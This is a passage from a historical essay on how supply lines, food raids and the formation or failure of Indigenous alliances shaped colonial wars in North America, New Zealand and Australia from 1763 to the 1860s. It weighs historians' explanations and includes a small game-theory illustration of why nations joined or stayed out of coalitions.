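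Wealth did not guarantee supplies either. Britain initially sent more than 20,000 soldiers to the Crimean War of 1854–56 with only 44 supply officials, and men starved while food rotted aboard ships in the harbour. According to Taylor, four soldiers died from the officials' incompetence for every one killed by the Russians.

### Detroit and Fort Pitt, 1763

Pontiac had planned to take Detroit by surprise. When that failed, he had to besiege it with about 460 warriors and no store of food for a long campaign. His men took cattle and corn from the French farmers along the river, who soon complained to him.

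A river connected the fort to Lake Erie and the British base at Niagara. Warriors could stop small boats, and in late May they captured most of a supply convoy camped on the lake's north shore. But they had no good way to stop an armed sailing vessel in open water. On 28 July Captain James Dalyell, Amherst's aide, slipped up the river in fog with 260 men and 20 boats. Church notes that on the way he had found a Huron village empty and destroyed its houses and crops. Dalyell died a few days later at Bloody Run, but most of his men survived to strengthen the garrison.

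The need to hunt in winter limited how long the besiegers could stay. Families split into small camps so that no single area ran out of game, and they needed their hunters with them. Church writes that the leaders agreed in October to separate for this hunt, while the garrison could live through the winter on stored flour. Conn (2020), in *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America*, gives more weight to the news that France had made peace, and to disease and the difficulty of holding the coalition together. The hunt explains well why the siege ended in autumn but not why nobody resumed it in spring, which the French peace explains better.

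The British supply route had one very weak point at Niagara Falls, where everything bound for the upper lakes had to go overland. On 14 September Seneca warriors ambushed a wagon train there, and then the soldiers who came to rescue it, killing about 80 men. The British lost more lives that day than in any other action of the war, which helps to explain why they later insisted on taking the portage from the Seneca.

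Fort Pitt was harder to supply because everything from the east came over the mountains by a single military road. Delaware, Shawnee and Mingo fighters largely cut the fort off from June to August. Colonel Henry Bouquet set out from Carlisle, Pennsylvania, on 18 July with 460 men. Expecting an attack, he left his wagons at Fort Ligonier and went on with packhorses.

Warriors attacked Bouquet's force early in the afternoon of 5 August, 25 miles short of Fort Pitt. Bouquet had meant to water his men and animals at a creek called Bushy Run, but the warriors caught him on a hill before he reached it. His men built a wall of supply packs around the wounded and spent a hot night without water. In the morning about 500 warriors attacked again. Bouquet pulled back part of his line as if it were collapsing, and when the warriors ran forward, a hidden company fired into their flank and charged with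 bayonets. The warriors withdrew, and the soldiers could then drink.

Bouquet had lost about a quarter of his force, with 50 killed and 60 wounded. Conn adds that he also lost most of his horses and had to destroy many of the provisions he was bringing. Fort Pitt therefore got far less food than he had set out with. But he ended the siege and evacuated the civilians who had been sharing the garrison's rations.

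The British were much worse at feeding an army once it left its boats. In 1764 Colonel John Bradstreet took about 1,400 men along Lake Erie with orders to march inland against the Shawnee and Delaware. He refused, partly because he was short of supplies. On the way back a storm destroyed half his boats, and about 150 men had to walk to Niagara, some of whom died of hunger and exposure. In 1813, losing control of Lake Erie left Tecumseh's British allies unable to feed their army.

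### Wayne's forts and the Maumee cornfields, 1794

The United States had the same difficulty in the Ohio country. When the confederacy destroyed St Clair's army in 1791, one of his two regular regiments was away protecting a late supply convoy. His successor, Wayne, advanced in stages. Late in 1793 he built Fort Greenville, roughly 70 miles north of the Ohio River, and then Fort Recovery on the site of St Clair's defeat. Each fort held stores for the next advance and gave convoys somewhere safe to stop.

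The confederacy's leaders understood that the forts kept the American army supplied. On 30 June 1794 well over a thousand warriors attacked a packhorse convoy outside Fort Recovery and killed or captured about 300 horses. Many of them then attacked the fort without cannon and suffered heavy losses. Warriors from the upper lakes quarrelled with their allies over the attack and went home. A gathering of that size was also hard to feed for long.

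Wayne marched north at the end of July with about 3,500 men. On 8 August he reached the place where the Auglaize and Maumee rivers meet. Several nations had moved their towns there, but he found the towns deserted. He told the secretary of war that he had never seen such immense fields of corn from Canada to Florida. His soldiers ate from the fields while they built another fort, Fort Defiance.

Hunger also affected the battle at Fallen Timbers on 20 August. The warriors expected Wayne on the 18th and fasted, as was their custom before fighting, but he stopped to build a camp for his baggage. By the time he advanced, several hundred men had gone to find food, and those who remained faced perhaps three times their number. Only a few dozen men died on each side. Wayne's troops then destroyed corn and villages along about fifty miles of the Maumee. It was nearly harvest time, too late to replant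 before winter.

In October 1790 General Josiah Harmar's troops burned about 20,000 bushels of corn at the Miami towns, near the head of the Maumee, and then went home. Burning the corn was not enough to defeat the confederacy, which survived the winter and won its greatest victory the next year. In the autumn of 1794 Wayne built a fort at the same towns, so that anyone who replanted there would be doing so beside an American garrison.

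### Building a supply line to the Waikato

The invasion of the Waikato is the best documented example in these wars of how an army fed itself in Indigenous country. Taylor describes how, starting in December 1861, Grey had imperial troops build a road south from Auckland to the Mangatāwhiri stream, the northern boundary of the King's country. They covered timber with broken stone so that wagons could use the road in winter. It was finished in March 1863 and cost £40,000. The army also created a Transport Corps with soldiers as drivers. Soldiers cost one shilling a day, while civilians cost eight, and officers could order soldiers into danger.

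Māori had been preparing as well. From late 1861 they planted crops at Pukekawa and Paparata to feed war parties near Auckland. Soon after the war began, colonists searched two creeks near the town and found 18 new canoes, enough for about a thousand men.

General Cameron's troops crossed the stream on 12 July 1863. Five days later, while he was driving Māori off the first ridge, another war party attacked a convoy on the road behind him. More raids on wagons and farms followed. Cameron reported at the end of July that "the bush is now so infested with natives" that guarding the road took up much of his force, and that he could not advance without reinforcements. He stayed where he was for three months. Belich calculated that by October the supply line occupied four-fifths of the available troops.

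In the most damaging raid, on 7 September, between 100 and 200 men attacked Camerontown, a depot on the lower Waikato River guarded by Māori allies of the government. The attackers killed the magistrate who ran the canoe transport, destroyed oats, maize and bran, and burned many tarpaulins. The army had few storage sheds, so without the tarpaulins it lost large amounts of food to rain in the following months.

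The raids also disrupted Auckland. By late October nearly every man there between 15 and 54 was on military duty, including boatbuilders, blacksmiths and bakers whom the army needed at their trades. The settlers now relied on the same men to fight and to work, as Māori always had. Wheat production fell, and the price of flour rose to £30 a ton, more than twice what the army was paying under its contract. But early in 1864 the army brought in two shiploads of flour from Tasmania at £20 a ton, while Māori in the Waikato had no such way to replace a lost harvest.

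Cameron used the delay to clear the bush for 180 metres beside the road, build more redoubts and enlarge the Transport Corps.

| Transport Corps, Auckland province | 1 July 1863 | 1 December 1863 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2 | 6 |
| Officers | 2 | 13 |
| Other ranks | 230 | 719 |
| Horses | 228 | 926 |
| Bullocks | 228 | 179 |

### Why Māori gave up the raids

The raids worked better than anything else Māori tried in the Waikato, but Māori stopped making them. Gustavus von Tempsky, an officer in a colonial ranger unit, could not understand why. He thought Māori did not harass the army half as much as they could have, although the country was ideal for ambushes.

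Taylor lists several explanations offered by others. River steamers made the army less dependent on the road. The Waikato Militia, a force of military settlers, took over guard duty. One Māori veteran later said their war council had disapproved of picking off individuals, because "war is not won by killing stragglers".

The first two explanations depend on when the change happened, which Taylor puts at the end of September. The larger steamer, *Pioneer*, reached the river only on 3 October, and the militia began to arrive later that month, so neither could have caused a change in September. But Taylor's date seems slightly early, since a war party killed eight militiamen at Mauku, south-west of Auckland, on 23 October. If the raids ended around then, both explanations become plausible. The season may also have mattered, because September and October are planting months in New Zealand and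 some of the raiders would have had gardens to plant.

Māori leaders may also have thought they had to defend the river. Small parties could delay Cameron, but only a large garrison behind earthworks could hope to keep him from the villages and fields of the central Waikato. They built big forts at Meremere, Rangiriri and Paterangi, and manned them through what Belich calls a shift system, in which war parties served for a time, then went home to work while others replaced them. This let Māori hold the forts for months, but the garrison on any given day was only part of the force the tribes could raise.

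### The river and the food stores at Rangiaowhia

With two armoured steamers on the river, Cameron could land troops behind the Māori forts. When he did so at the end of October, the garrison of Meremere left. Rangiriri fell on 20 November after assaults in which his troops suffered heavy casualties, and in December he occupied Ngāruawāhia, the King's capital. He set up depots at short intervals as he advanced, which helped when the river fell in summer and the steamer *Pioneer* could no longer use the lower stretches. Wagons, rowing boats, packhorses and the canoes of Māori allies carried supplies between the sections that steamers could reach.

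The supply system nearly failed because the army had grown so much. In July Cameron had 3,000 men in the field and a forward base 60 kilometres from Auckland. By late December he had 12,000 men and a base more than 100 kilometres away. Soldiers handled some loads sixteen times on the journey and stole so much rum that the navy refused to take responsibility for the cargo.

Before advancing up the Waipā, a tributary of the Waikato, Cameron wanted ten days' rations for 3,500 men at a forward depot. Each soldier's daily allowance included 1¼ pounds of bread, a pound of meat and a pound of potatoes. Ten days of this food for the whole force weighed about 50 tons, or two full loads for the smaller steamer, *Avon*. One supply officer considered feed for the horses and bullocks the hardest problem. Filling the depot took until 25 January.

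On 8 February the steamer *Avon* hit a snag in the Waipā and sank with ten days' supplies. A replacement ran aground on its way upriver and had to go back for repairs. For six days the army lived on its reserves and on what packhorses and canoes could bring. Then the repaired steamer arrived with food for five more days. Cameron and his naval commander later thought that a slightly longer delay would have forced them to retreat. Māori war parties could have made the shortage much worse by attacking the riverbank, but they were concentrating on Paterangi.

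Paterangi was a group of four forts with about 2,000 defenders. That was every fighting man from a population of 6,000, by the missionaries' rule of thumb. Packhorses brought their food from Rangiaowhia, a farming village behind the lines. On the night of 20 February, Cameron led about a thousand men silently around the forts instead of attacking them, and entered Rangiaowhia at dawn. Twelve Māori and five soldiers died in the fighting there.

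Māori remembered the raid as treachery because they had understood that women, children and old people would be safe if they stayed away from the forts. Taylor replies that the village was the army's main food store, and therefore as legitimate a target as the depot at Camerontown. This explains why Cameron wanted the village, but does not address the complaint that he attacked people who believed they were under his protection.

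The defenders abandoned Paterangi the next morning, leaving large quantities of food in its storage pits. More than 500 of them began digging in on a ridge near Rangiaowhia, and on 22 February Cameron's troops drove them off it. The army gained 3,000 acres of wheat and vegetables at Rangiaowhia and the neighbouring village of Kihikihi, with enough potatoes to feed the whole field force through the winter.

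The last battle of the campaign was at Ōrākau, from 31 March to 2 April. About 300 people, including women and children, held an unfinished fort with no water. They ate raw potatoes to relieve their thirst, and when they ran out of bullets they fired peach stones and plugs of wood. The army issued some 40,000 cartridges in a single day, more than 130 for each person inside. Taylor says the loss of the farms had already defeated the defenders. But he also says the fort was badly sited, and a better site might have given them water even after they lost their farms.

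Food then became the main target in Taranaki, where fighting had resumed. Troops went from village to village pulling up crops. W.S. Atkinson, a settler, thought that ruining even one acre of Māori potatoes did more to end the war than killing a man. At the village of Tū-tū, in March 1864, soldiers met only a few old men, women and children. The troops burned the houses and tore up about 15 acres of maize, potatoes, taro and kūmara (sweet potato). In early 1866 one general destroyed 21 villages and seven forts in six weeks.

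### Logistics or numbers

Belich concluded that the British won by "overwhelming numbers". Taylor thinks this leaves out how those numbers reached the battlefield. In the 1840s and in Taranaki in 1860, British commanders planned around the supplies they had. By 1863 they were organising supplies to suit their plans, which targeted their enemies' food. The army's experience in the Crimea supports Taylor's view, since a large force from the same rich country had starved there within reach of its own ships.

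Still, the two causes are hard to separate, as the Waikato campaign shows. When raids stopped Cameron in July, he asked for more men. Only a large force could leave four soldiers on the road for each one at the front and still advance. By January, though, the extra men were eating food faster than the boats could deliver it, so greater numbers helped Cameron only as long as his transport could supply them.

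Taylor's conclusion is reasonable, and more moderate than his opening claim that logistics mattered more than any advantage in quantity. He accepts that Māori were probably bound to lose, but argues that British resources alone do not explain their defeat. His evidence about the Māori side is thinner, because he chose to study British logistics and left Māori logistics largely to others. Belich suggested that the Ngāti Hauā tribe abandoned its mountain forts in April 1864 because supplies had run out, but Taylor found no evidence of this, and the troops who arrived found ploughs and well-cultivated land. The King's followers were not starved into surrender either. They moved south of the Pūniu river, into farming country that Cameron's army never entered.

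### Raids on farms and flocks in Australia

Aboriginal groups were less able than Māori to stop an army, but they could ruin a farm. In 1794 the colonial government began granting land on the fertile flats of the Hawkesbury River, north-west of Sydney. Farmers there dug up the Darug people's yam beds to plant maize. When the maize ripened, Darug people came in large groups with nets and blankets to carry it away.

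The farms were becoming the colony's main source of grain, so the government treated this as a serious threat. In 1795 Captain William Paterson, the acting governor, sent about 60 soldiers with orders to kill any Aboriginal people they found and hang up the bodies as a warning. The soldiers reported killing seven or eight people. Paterson told London that the colony would otherwise have lost the benefit of settling the river.

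The raids continued on and off for twenty years, and some attackers also burned wheat and buildings. Manera calls the fighting around these river settlements "economic warfare". Raiders may have taken ripe maize just to eat, since farms had replaced the yams, but burning wheat stacks makes most sense as an attempt to drive farmers out. Many raids probably served both purposes.

Indigenous groups sometimes won concessions. In 1804 Aboriginal men from the lower Hawkesbury told Governor Philip Gidley King that they wanted to keep the few places left to them on the river. King thought this fair and promised to allow no more farms downstream, but fighting broke out again within months.

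On the sheep frontier, raiders drove off hundreds of animals at a time, penned them in yards they had built in the bush, and crippled or killed those they could not keep. A shepherd who survived an attack often refused to go back, and his employer had to pay more to replace him. Some groups attacked transport. In September 1843 warriors under Multuggerah, a leader in the country west of Brisbane, ambushed three supply wagons on the road to the Darling Downs and forced their armed escort to flee. The government then posted soldiers at the foot of the range to protect the road, much as Cameron did on a larger scale twenty years later.

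People who raided for flour risked being poisoned. At Kilcoy station, north of Brisbane, dozens of Aboriginal people died in 1842 after eating flour that, by most accounts, shepherds had poisoned.

Raids could bankrupt a grazier without much affecting the colony's economy. Between 1836 and 1851, Port Phillip's flocks grew at an average continuous rate of 38 per cent a year, including sheep that graziers brought in from elsewhere. Taking a thousand sheep in one night was impressive and dangerous, but at that rate a district with a million sheep would replace them in about a day.

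The owner's losses were also easier to replace than the raiders'. He could borrow in Sydney or Melbourne, buy more stock and hire another shepherd, or sell the lease to someone willing to try again. Aboriginal families had no similar way to recover. Every season, more sheep ate the plants these families lived on, and a raid that fed them for a week could bring armed riders to their camp.

Raids slowed settlement most where graziers were already struggling. Around 1870 settlers abandoned many new cattle and sheep stations near the Gulf of Carpentaria, in far northern Queensland. Aboriginal attacks were one reason, but fever, distance and low wool prices also made the stations hard to keep going. No one can say how many would have survived without the attacks. Graziers came back later in the decade, when prospects improved.

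## Division and alliance among Indigenous peoples

Raiders could keep settlers out of a district for a season or longer, but people in the next district were often at peace with the settlers, and some fought on the settlers' side. Indigenous peoples had never been united, though many accounts imply that they had by listing disunity among the causes of defeat. The Shawnee and the Choctaw spoke unrelated languages and lived hundreds of miles apart, and Choctaw scouts had served in Wayne's army against the Shawnee in 1794. In New Zealand and Australia too, people were loyal first to their tribe or clan, and its oldest enemies were usually its neighbours.

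A nation could have sound reasons to join the settlers. It might gain guns, wages or better terms for its land. It might also have more to fear from a strong neighbouring nation than from a colony that still looked small.

### When joining pays

Nations that all wanted to stop the settlers could still fail to fight together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten nations border a colony and at least six must fight to hold it back. Each nation that fights suffers losses worth 3, win or lose. If six or more fight, each of them keeps land worth 10 and ends up with 7. If fewer fight, each of them loses its land and ends up with −3. A nation that stays out makes its own treaty with the colony and keeps land worth 4, whatever the outcome.

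Let p be a nation's chance of winning if it joins. Joining is worth 7p − 3(1 − p) on average, or 10p − 3, which is more than the 4 it gets by staying out only if p is above 0.7. All ten nations would do better by fighting together, because each would get 7 instead of 4. But each has good reason to stay out unless it is more than 70 per cent sure that enough others will fight.

Small doubts about whether others will join can keep a nation out of the alliance. A nation that joins needs at least five of the other nine to join too. If each of the nine independently has a 60 per cent chance of joining, the chance that at least five do so is 73 per cent, and joining is slightly better than staying out. If each has a 55 per cent chance, the figure drops to 62 per cent and staying out is better. The colony can also keep nations out by offering more to those that stay neutral. If neutral nations can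 keep land worth 6, a nation has to be more than 90 per cent sure that at least five others will join before it does.

Real coalitions were also hard to form because a nation would do better to let others fight if their victory would protect it anyway. Nations also seldom decided as one, since older leaders and young warriors often chose differently. Coalition builders had to convince each nation that the others would join, or make a separate treaty less attractive.

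### Neolin's message and Pontiac's network

In 1761 Seneca messengers came to Detroit with a belt of wampum, the shell beads that envoys carried to prove they spoke for their nation. They proposed that the nations attack the British forts together. The nations at Detroit did not trust the plan, and Huron leaders reported it to the British commander.

A similar plan worked two years later, partly because Neolin had given people from different nations a common cause. He described a journey to the Master of Life, the creator, and drew the road to heaven on a deerskin, with the colonists' vices blocking the way. Followers carried copies of the drawing from town to town. People who adopted his prayers and gave up rum also showed their neighbours that they supported the cause.

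Pontiac changed the message to suit his plans. In his version, the Master of Life wanted the British driven out but had no quarrel with the French, whose help Pontiac hoped for. He and his allies sent war belts around the lakes, and the attacks came so close together that the British suspected the French of directing them. According to Church, the British could not believe that Native leaders had managed it themselves. Church credits the historian Richard Middleton as the first to give proper weight to the coordination between Pontiac and the other nations.

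Even so, nobody could give orders to the whole coalition. On 2 June 1763, Ojibwe men playing a ball game outside Fort Michilimackinac, where Lakes Huron and Michigan meet, followed the ball through the gate and captured the fort. They had not consulted the Ottawa of nearby L'Arbre Croche, who belonged to Pontiac's nation. These Ottawa took charge of the surviving soldiers and later escorted them to Montreal.

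The Haudenosaunee were the largest group to stay out of Pontiac's War, although some of their members, mostly western Seneca, fought. Sir William Johnson, who lived in Mohawk country and had a Mohawk partner, Molly Brant, kept the other five of the Six Nations at peace with the British. In early 1764 he sent Haudenosaunee war parties against Delaware towns on the upper Susquehanna River, and they brought back about forty prisoners. The Haudenosaunee had long claimed authority over the Delaware and Shawnee. British support gave that claim practical force, which a victory by the Ohio nations would have ended. In 1768 the Haudenosaunee used the same claim to sell Kentucky.

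### Tecumseh and the nations that refused

Tenskwatawa's religion went further than Neolin's in treating Native people as one. He taught that the Great Serpent, not the Master of Life, had created the Americans. According to American Indian magazine, his movement spread quickly but unevenly, drawing pilgrims from as far away as Ojibwe country while older chiefs nearer home resisted it.

Tecumseh's claim that all the nations owned the land in common also had a practical purpose. The nation in the example above stays out because it can make its own treaty, which it could not do if every sale needed the consent of the other nations. But the rule worked only if people obeyed it, and the United States kept buying land from any leader who would sign. After the Fort Wayne purchase, Tecumseh threatened the chiefs who had sold the land.

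Tecumseh Material Culture's *Resistance and War* lists Ojibwe, Ottawa, Potawatomi, Shawnee, Winnebago and Kickapoo people among his main supporters, with Wyandot, Delaware, Miami and others joining them. Most of these supporters were young and rejected the land sales their elders had made. The confederacy therefore caused divisions within nations, including Tecumseh's own.

Most Shawnee in Ohio followed Black Hoof, an old war leader who had fought the Americans for years before signing the Treaty of Greenville. At Wapakoneta, in western Ohio, his people fenced fields and raised livestock with help from a Quaker missionary. Black Hoof hoped that Americans would leave his people alone because they farmed and had a treaty. Some Shawnee have continued to share Black Hoof's view of Tecumseh. George Blanchard, governor of the Absentee Shawnee, told American Indian magazine that some of his people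 considered Tecumseh "more or less a troublemaker" and that Tecumseh did not come from the clan that supplied chiefs.

Black Hoof's policy kept the Wapakoneta Shawnee on their land until 1832, when the United States moved them west of the Mississippi. Tecumseh's followers had lost Prophetstown about twenty years earlier. Blaming Black Hoof for Tecumseh's failure would require explaining how he could have known in 1808 that keeping the treaty would not work.

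Tecumseh also failed to win over the large southern nations in 1811, including the Choctaw and Chickasaw. The Chickasaw had fought northern nations for generations, and neither they nor the Choctaw had lost as much land to Americans as the Shawnee had. Pushmataha, a Choctaw leader, spoke against Tecumseh and later led warriors on the American side.

### Tippecanoe, November 1811

Harrison took advantage of Tecumseh's absence in the south to attack Prophetstown. The town had just come through a very hard winter, and its leader, the prophet Tenskwatawa, had little experience of war. He promised his fighters that the Master of Life would protect them. In the dark on 7 November they killed or wounded nearly 190 of Harrison's thousand men and probably lost fewer themselves. The fact that any of them died mattered more than how many, because it showed the survivors that Tenskwatawa's promise was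 false.

Tecumseh's confederacy survived the Battle of Tippecanoe, although historians have often treated the battle as its end. Tecumseh Material Culture reports that by June 1812, seven months later, Tecumseh had brought the confederacy back to nearly its strength of the year before. American Indian magazine, by contrast, says that he came home to find his plan shattered. The battle ruined the Prophet's reputation and left Tecumseh as the main leader, and the approaching war between Britain and the United States gave nations a new reason to join.

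That also made the coalition dependent on one man. After his death in 1813, the Ottawa leader Naiwash said of the nations, "we do not listen to one another".

### The Creek civil war, 1813–14

Tecumseh's mother was Creek, and some of her people supported his message. The Creeks were a confederacy of several dozen towns in what are now Alabama and Georgia. Their National Council worked with Benjamin Hawkins, the federal agent, who encouraged the Creeks to take up plough farming and private property. Some Creek leaders already owned cattle, plantations and slaves. Their opponents, known as Red Sticks after their red war clubs, followed prophets who wanted to end these practices.

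In early 1813 a Creek party returning from the north killed settler families near the Ohio River. Hawkins demanded punishment, and the Council had the men killed. Red Sticks then attacked towns loyal to the Council. That summer, Mississippi Territory militia ambushed a Red Stick party bringing gunpowder from Spanish Florida, and on 30 August the Red Sticks stormed Fort Mims, a settler stockade north of Mobile. They killed about 250 people, including many from mixed Creek and European families, and the war among Creeks became a war with the United States.

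Andrew Jackson, a Tennessee militia general, ended the Creek War on 27 March 1814 at Horseshoe Bend on the Tallapoosa River. About a thousand Red Sticks had built a log wall across the neck of the bend, and Jackson's two cannon fired at it for about two hours with little effect. His Cherokee and Creek allies then swam the river behind the defenders, took their canoes and ferried men across to attack from the rear. Jackson's infantry charged the wall while the Red Sticks were fighting in both directions. More than 800 Red Sticks died.

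In August 1814, Jackson made the Creeks cede more than 20 million acres, a larger area than the northern nations had lost at Greenville. Much of the land belonged to Creeks who had fought for him. By the end of 1838 the United States had removed most of the Creeks, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Cherokee west of the Mississippi. Helping Jackson had delayed the southern nations' removal by at most a generation. Staying neutral might have been no better, and the Red Sticks had lost most of their men fighting him in 1814.

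### How far the Kīngitanga reached

Māori had a better-organised alliance than Pontiac or Tecumseh. In the early 1850s two chiefs from the lower North Island, Tāmihana Te Rauparaha and Mātene Te Whiwhi, promoted the idea of a Māori monarch who could protect the land. At Pūkawa on Lake Taupō in 1856, tribes from both islands pegged ropes around a flagstaff, each representing a tribe's mountain. Sorrenson (1963) describes the movement as conservative. It tried to unite the tribes and to restore the mana (authority) of chiefs over individuals. Chiefs needed that authority to stop them selling land.

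Joining the Māori King movement meant accepting another tribe's leader, which some great chiefs refused to do. Te Kani-a-Takirau, the leading chief of the East Coast, turned down the kingship, saying he was already a king through his ancestors. Te Ara records that he added that his mountain did not move. O'Malley writes in his newsletter, Unsettling, that even Pōtatau Te Wherowhero's own tribe, Waikato, was not unanimous about installing him as the first King. Most of Ngāpuhi, the northern tribe that had fought on both sides in the war of 1845–46, stayed out.

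The government worked to widen these divisions. In July 1860 Governor Gore Browne invited about 200 chiefs to a conference at Kohimarama, in Auckland, but left out those from Waikato and Taranaki. NZHistory says the chiefs neither endorsed the war in Taranaki nor condemned the Kīngitanga. But Te Ara says a large majority blamed the Taranaki tribes for the war and criticised the Kīngitanga, and that tribes which had supported it at Pūkawa no longer did. On either account, the King could not count on most of the chiefs who attended.

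King Tāwhiao's followers were divided over how to respond to the government. Wiremu Tamihana, who had arranged the truce in Taranaki in 1861, was ready to accept government magistrates, and the king's advisers also wanted peace. Others, including Rewi Maniapoto of Ngāti Maniapoto, were less willing to compromise. The invasion of 1863 ended the argument. The historian Belgrave writes that before the invasion the tribes of the region had kept their independence while recognising the authority of the Queen and the governor, and that the war turned them into secessionists.

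The Kīngitanga's most damaging failure of unity came in early 1864. While Cameron's army faced the forts at Paterangi, seven or eight hundred men from the Bay of Plenty and the East Coast gathered to join the King. Their route crossed Te Arawa country around the Rotorua lakes. Te Arawa refused to let them pass and defeated them on the shores of Lake Rotoiti on 7–9 April, killing about twenty men and losing three.

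Cowan thought the reinforcements would at least have prolonged the war. They would have increased the garrison of 2,000 at Paterangi by more than a third. That alone might not have helped, because Cameron went round the forts. But a separate force of that size could have guarded the farms at Rangiaowhia, or attacked the riverbank in February while Cameron's army was nearly out of food.

### Why kūpapa fought for the Crown

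Te Arawa were defending their own country. Many had spent the previous seven years in the far north, digging kauri gum (fossil tree resin) and running a fleet of small trading ships. They sailed home when they heard an army meant to march through their land. The Crown had not sent them, and its local commissioner refused to give them weapons. William Mair, the officer to whom Tāwhiao would surrender his gun in 1881, collected sporting powder from British officers, and storekeepers gave him the lead linings of their tea chests.

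Older histories explained alliances like this one by loyalty to the Queen. Soutar (2000), in *Ngati Porou Leadership*, tests that explanation on Ngāti Porou, a tribe whose allegiances shifted within a year. Ngāti Porou men had marched in the army that Te Arawa turned back. In 1865 missionaries reached the East Coast preaching Pai Mārire, a new Māori religion whose followers the settlers called Hauhau. Ngāti Porou then split in two and fought a civil war.

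Rāpata Wahawaha became the best-known commander of the side allied with the Crown. Soutar argues that Wahawaha and his allies used the alliance to protect and advance the interests of their tribe, Ngāti Porou. Soutar belongs to Ngāti Porou, is related to his main informants, and says that others may find his account partisan. His connections also gave him access to family manuscripts that outsiders seldom saw, including Wahawaha's letter books. The results fit Soutar's argument. The Crown needed Ngāti Porou soldiers and went on recognising the authority of the chiefs who supplied them, and those chiefs gained power over local groups that had supported the King or Pai Mārire.

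Other tribes had other motives. NZHistory stresses old enmities, which the Crown's war gave them a chance to settle. Ron Crosby, in a history of the kūpapa, thinks revenge explains too little. *Māori and Crown relationships*, Morgan's review of the book, summarises the motives Crosby adds. Some chiefs saw the Treaty of Waitangi as a partnership and expected the Crown to honour it if they did. Some valued settlers for trade and as human shields, because the government rarely stepped into a dispute unless settlers were in danger. Fighters also earned wages and rations, though seldom as much as colonial soldiers. Morgan objects that Crosby relied mostly on Crown archives and made little use of Māori-language sources, where a chief's own reasons would most likely appear.

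Alliance with the Crown often benefited the generation that chose it. The historian Michael King, quoted by NZHistory, believed that kūpapa, the Māori who sided with the Crown, generally prospered after the wars and that most of their land escaped confiscation, but they still lost land through the Native Land Court.

### Tītokowaru's army

Tītokowaru's war in southern Taranaki is the clearest case of an Indigenous force that was winning until it lost its support. In 1868 settlers were moving onto land that the government had confiscated on paper. Tītokowaru began with only a few dozen fighters. NZHistory's *Tītokowaru's war* gives the numbers for his three main victories that year.

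| | Colonial force | Tītokowaru's force | Colonial losses | Tītokowaru's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turuturumōkai, 12 July | 22 | 60 | 10 killed, 6 wounded | 3 |
| Te Ngutu-o-te-Manu, 7 September | 360 | about 60 | over 50 killed or wounded | 3 |
| Moturoa, 7 November | 550 | about 200 | 19 killed, 20 wounded | 1 |

At Te Ngutu-o-te-Manu and Moturoa, colonial troops attacked forts that looked weak and were caught in crossfire from Tītokowaru's men, who were hidden in and around them. After the defeat at Te Ngutu-o-te-Manu in September, hundreds of colonial soldiers deserted or refused to re-enlist. Some of the government's Whanganui Māori allies also stopped fighting, because they thought Tītokowaru's mana was now stronger than the government's. After Moturoa, most of the colonial force left by ship to fight the prophet Te Kooti on the other side of the island, and Tītokowaru controlled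 nearly all of south Taranaki.

Tītokowaru then built his strongest fort, Tauranga-ika, with a maze of trenches and bomb-proof shelters. Colonel George Whitmore brought his army back to attack it, but on 3 February 1869 his men found it empty. Whitmore could think of no reason except fear, though he admitted that no troops in the world could have cut their way in against determined defenders. NZHistory's *Titokowaru's Tauranga-ika pa* gives as the most likely explanation that Tītokowaru had slept with the wife of one of his chiefs, which cost him so much mana that most of his followers would no longer fight under him. DigitalNZ's *The story of Tītokowaru 1868-69* lists war-weariness among the explanations historians have debated.

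Fear is the weakest of the three explanations, since these men had won every major fight. The affair is only alleged, and after seven months of war some of the fighters may have wanted to go home anyway. Whatever the reason, Tītokowaru had no way to make them stay. Cowan describes Tītokowaru's flight into the great inland swamp, without food or ammunition, while Whanganui Māori under Te Keepa Te Rangihiwinui pursued him. The government never caught him. Belich concludes, in NZHistory's *Kiwi of the Week*, that Tītokowaru lost his war but that the government hardly won it.

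### Recruiting the Native Police

Colonial governments in Australia wanted Aboriginal troopers because they could track people through country where white police got lost. The first lasting corps, formed near Melbourne in 1842, enlisted local men, including some of high standing. Uniforms, horses and guns gave them a status among the settlers that few other Aboriginal people could get.

Frederick Walker recruited his first fourteen troopers for the northern force in 1848 from the Murray and Murrumbidgee rivers, hundreds of kilometres south of the districts they were to patrol. They had no relatives in those districts, did not speak the local languages, and saw the people they attacked as foreigners. A trooper who deserted had to get home through the country of groups that had good reason to kill him.

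Later officers recruited within Queensland but still posted men away from their own country. Some joined for food, pay, a horse and a rifle. Others came from prison or enlisted under threat, often after settlers or police had broken up their communities. Many deserted despite the danger. It makes little sense to describe these later recruits as one side in an Aboriginal quarrel, because the colony had created the conditions in which they joined. But the force still depended on men from one region, such as the Murray, having no obligations to people from another, such as the Condamine.

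### Did Aboriginal groups ever fight together?

Kerkhove (2014), in *Tribal alliances with broader agendas?*, uses evidence from southern Queensland in the 1840s and 1850s to challenge historians' long-held assumption that Aboriginal resistance was local. Malcolm Prentis wrote in 1975 that resistance never went beyond a clan or a single tribe, and twenty years later a group of military historians argued that societies without rulers could not form alliances.

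The alliance he describes grew out of a food festival. Every three years or so, the bunya pines north-west of Brisbane produced a heavy crop of large edible seeds, and groups from across the region gathered for one to three months to share it, trade, settle disputes and exchange news. After the poisoning at Kilcoy in 1842, two runaway convicts who had lived among Aboriginal people reported that 14 or 15 groups had met there and vowed revenge. Three witnesses gave similar lists of the groups, which spoke several languages and came from Brisbane, Fraser Island, the Burnett River and elsewhere.

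In 1843 settlers abandoned almost all the stations they had started around Wide Bay and the upper Brisbane and Stanley rivers in the previous two years. The Wide Bay stations stayed empty for four years. The region had one or two thousand Europeans in the 1840s and perhaps 3,000 to 8,000 Aboriginal people, an unusual case in which settlers were outnumbered.

The best evidence for an alliance is what Aboriginal people did and said. Ludwig Leichhardt, a German explorer, watched painted warriors at the 1844 gathering reproach men who lived with the whites and no longer joined the battles. Dalaipi, a leader from the North Pine area near Brisbane, said his people's attacks were a response to the poisoning at Kilcoy. The poisoning had killed members of a different group, but he called the victims "us". Kerkhove also cites messengers, smoke signals and attacks on several stations at once.

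Other parts of the case are weaker. Much of the evidence comes from frightened colonists who wanted more police, and Kerkhove warns that writers of the period liked to exaggerate. Groups that left the same festival together might also have attacked stations in the same month without a joint plan. The alliance was limited too, since the people of Brisbane and Stradbroke Island sometimes preferred to side with the settlers. Still, the reported vow, the lists and the speeches are enough to reject the claim that such alliances were impossible.

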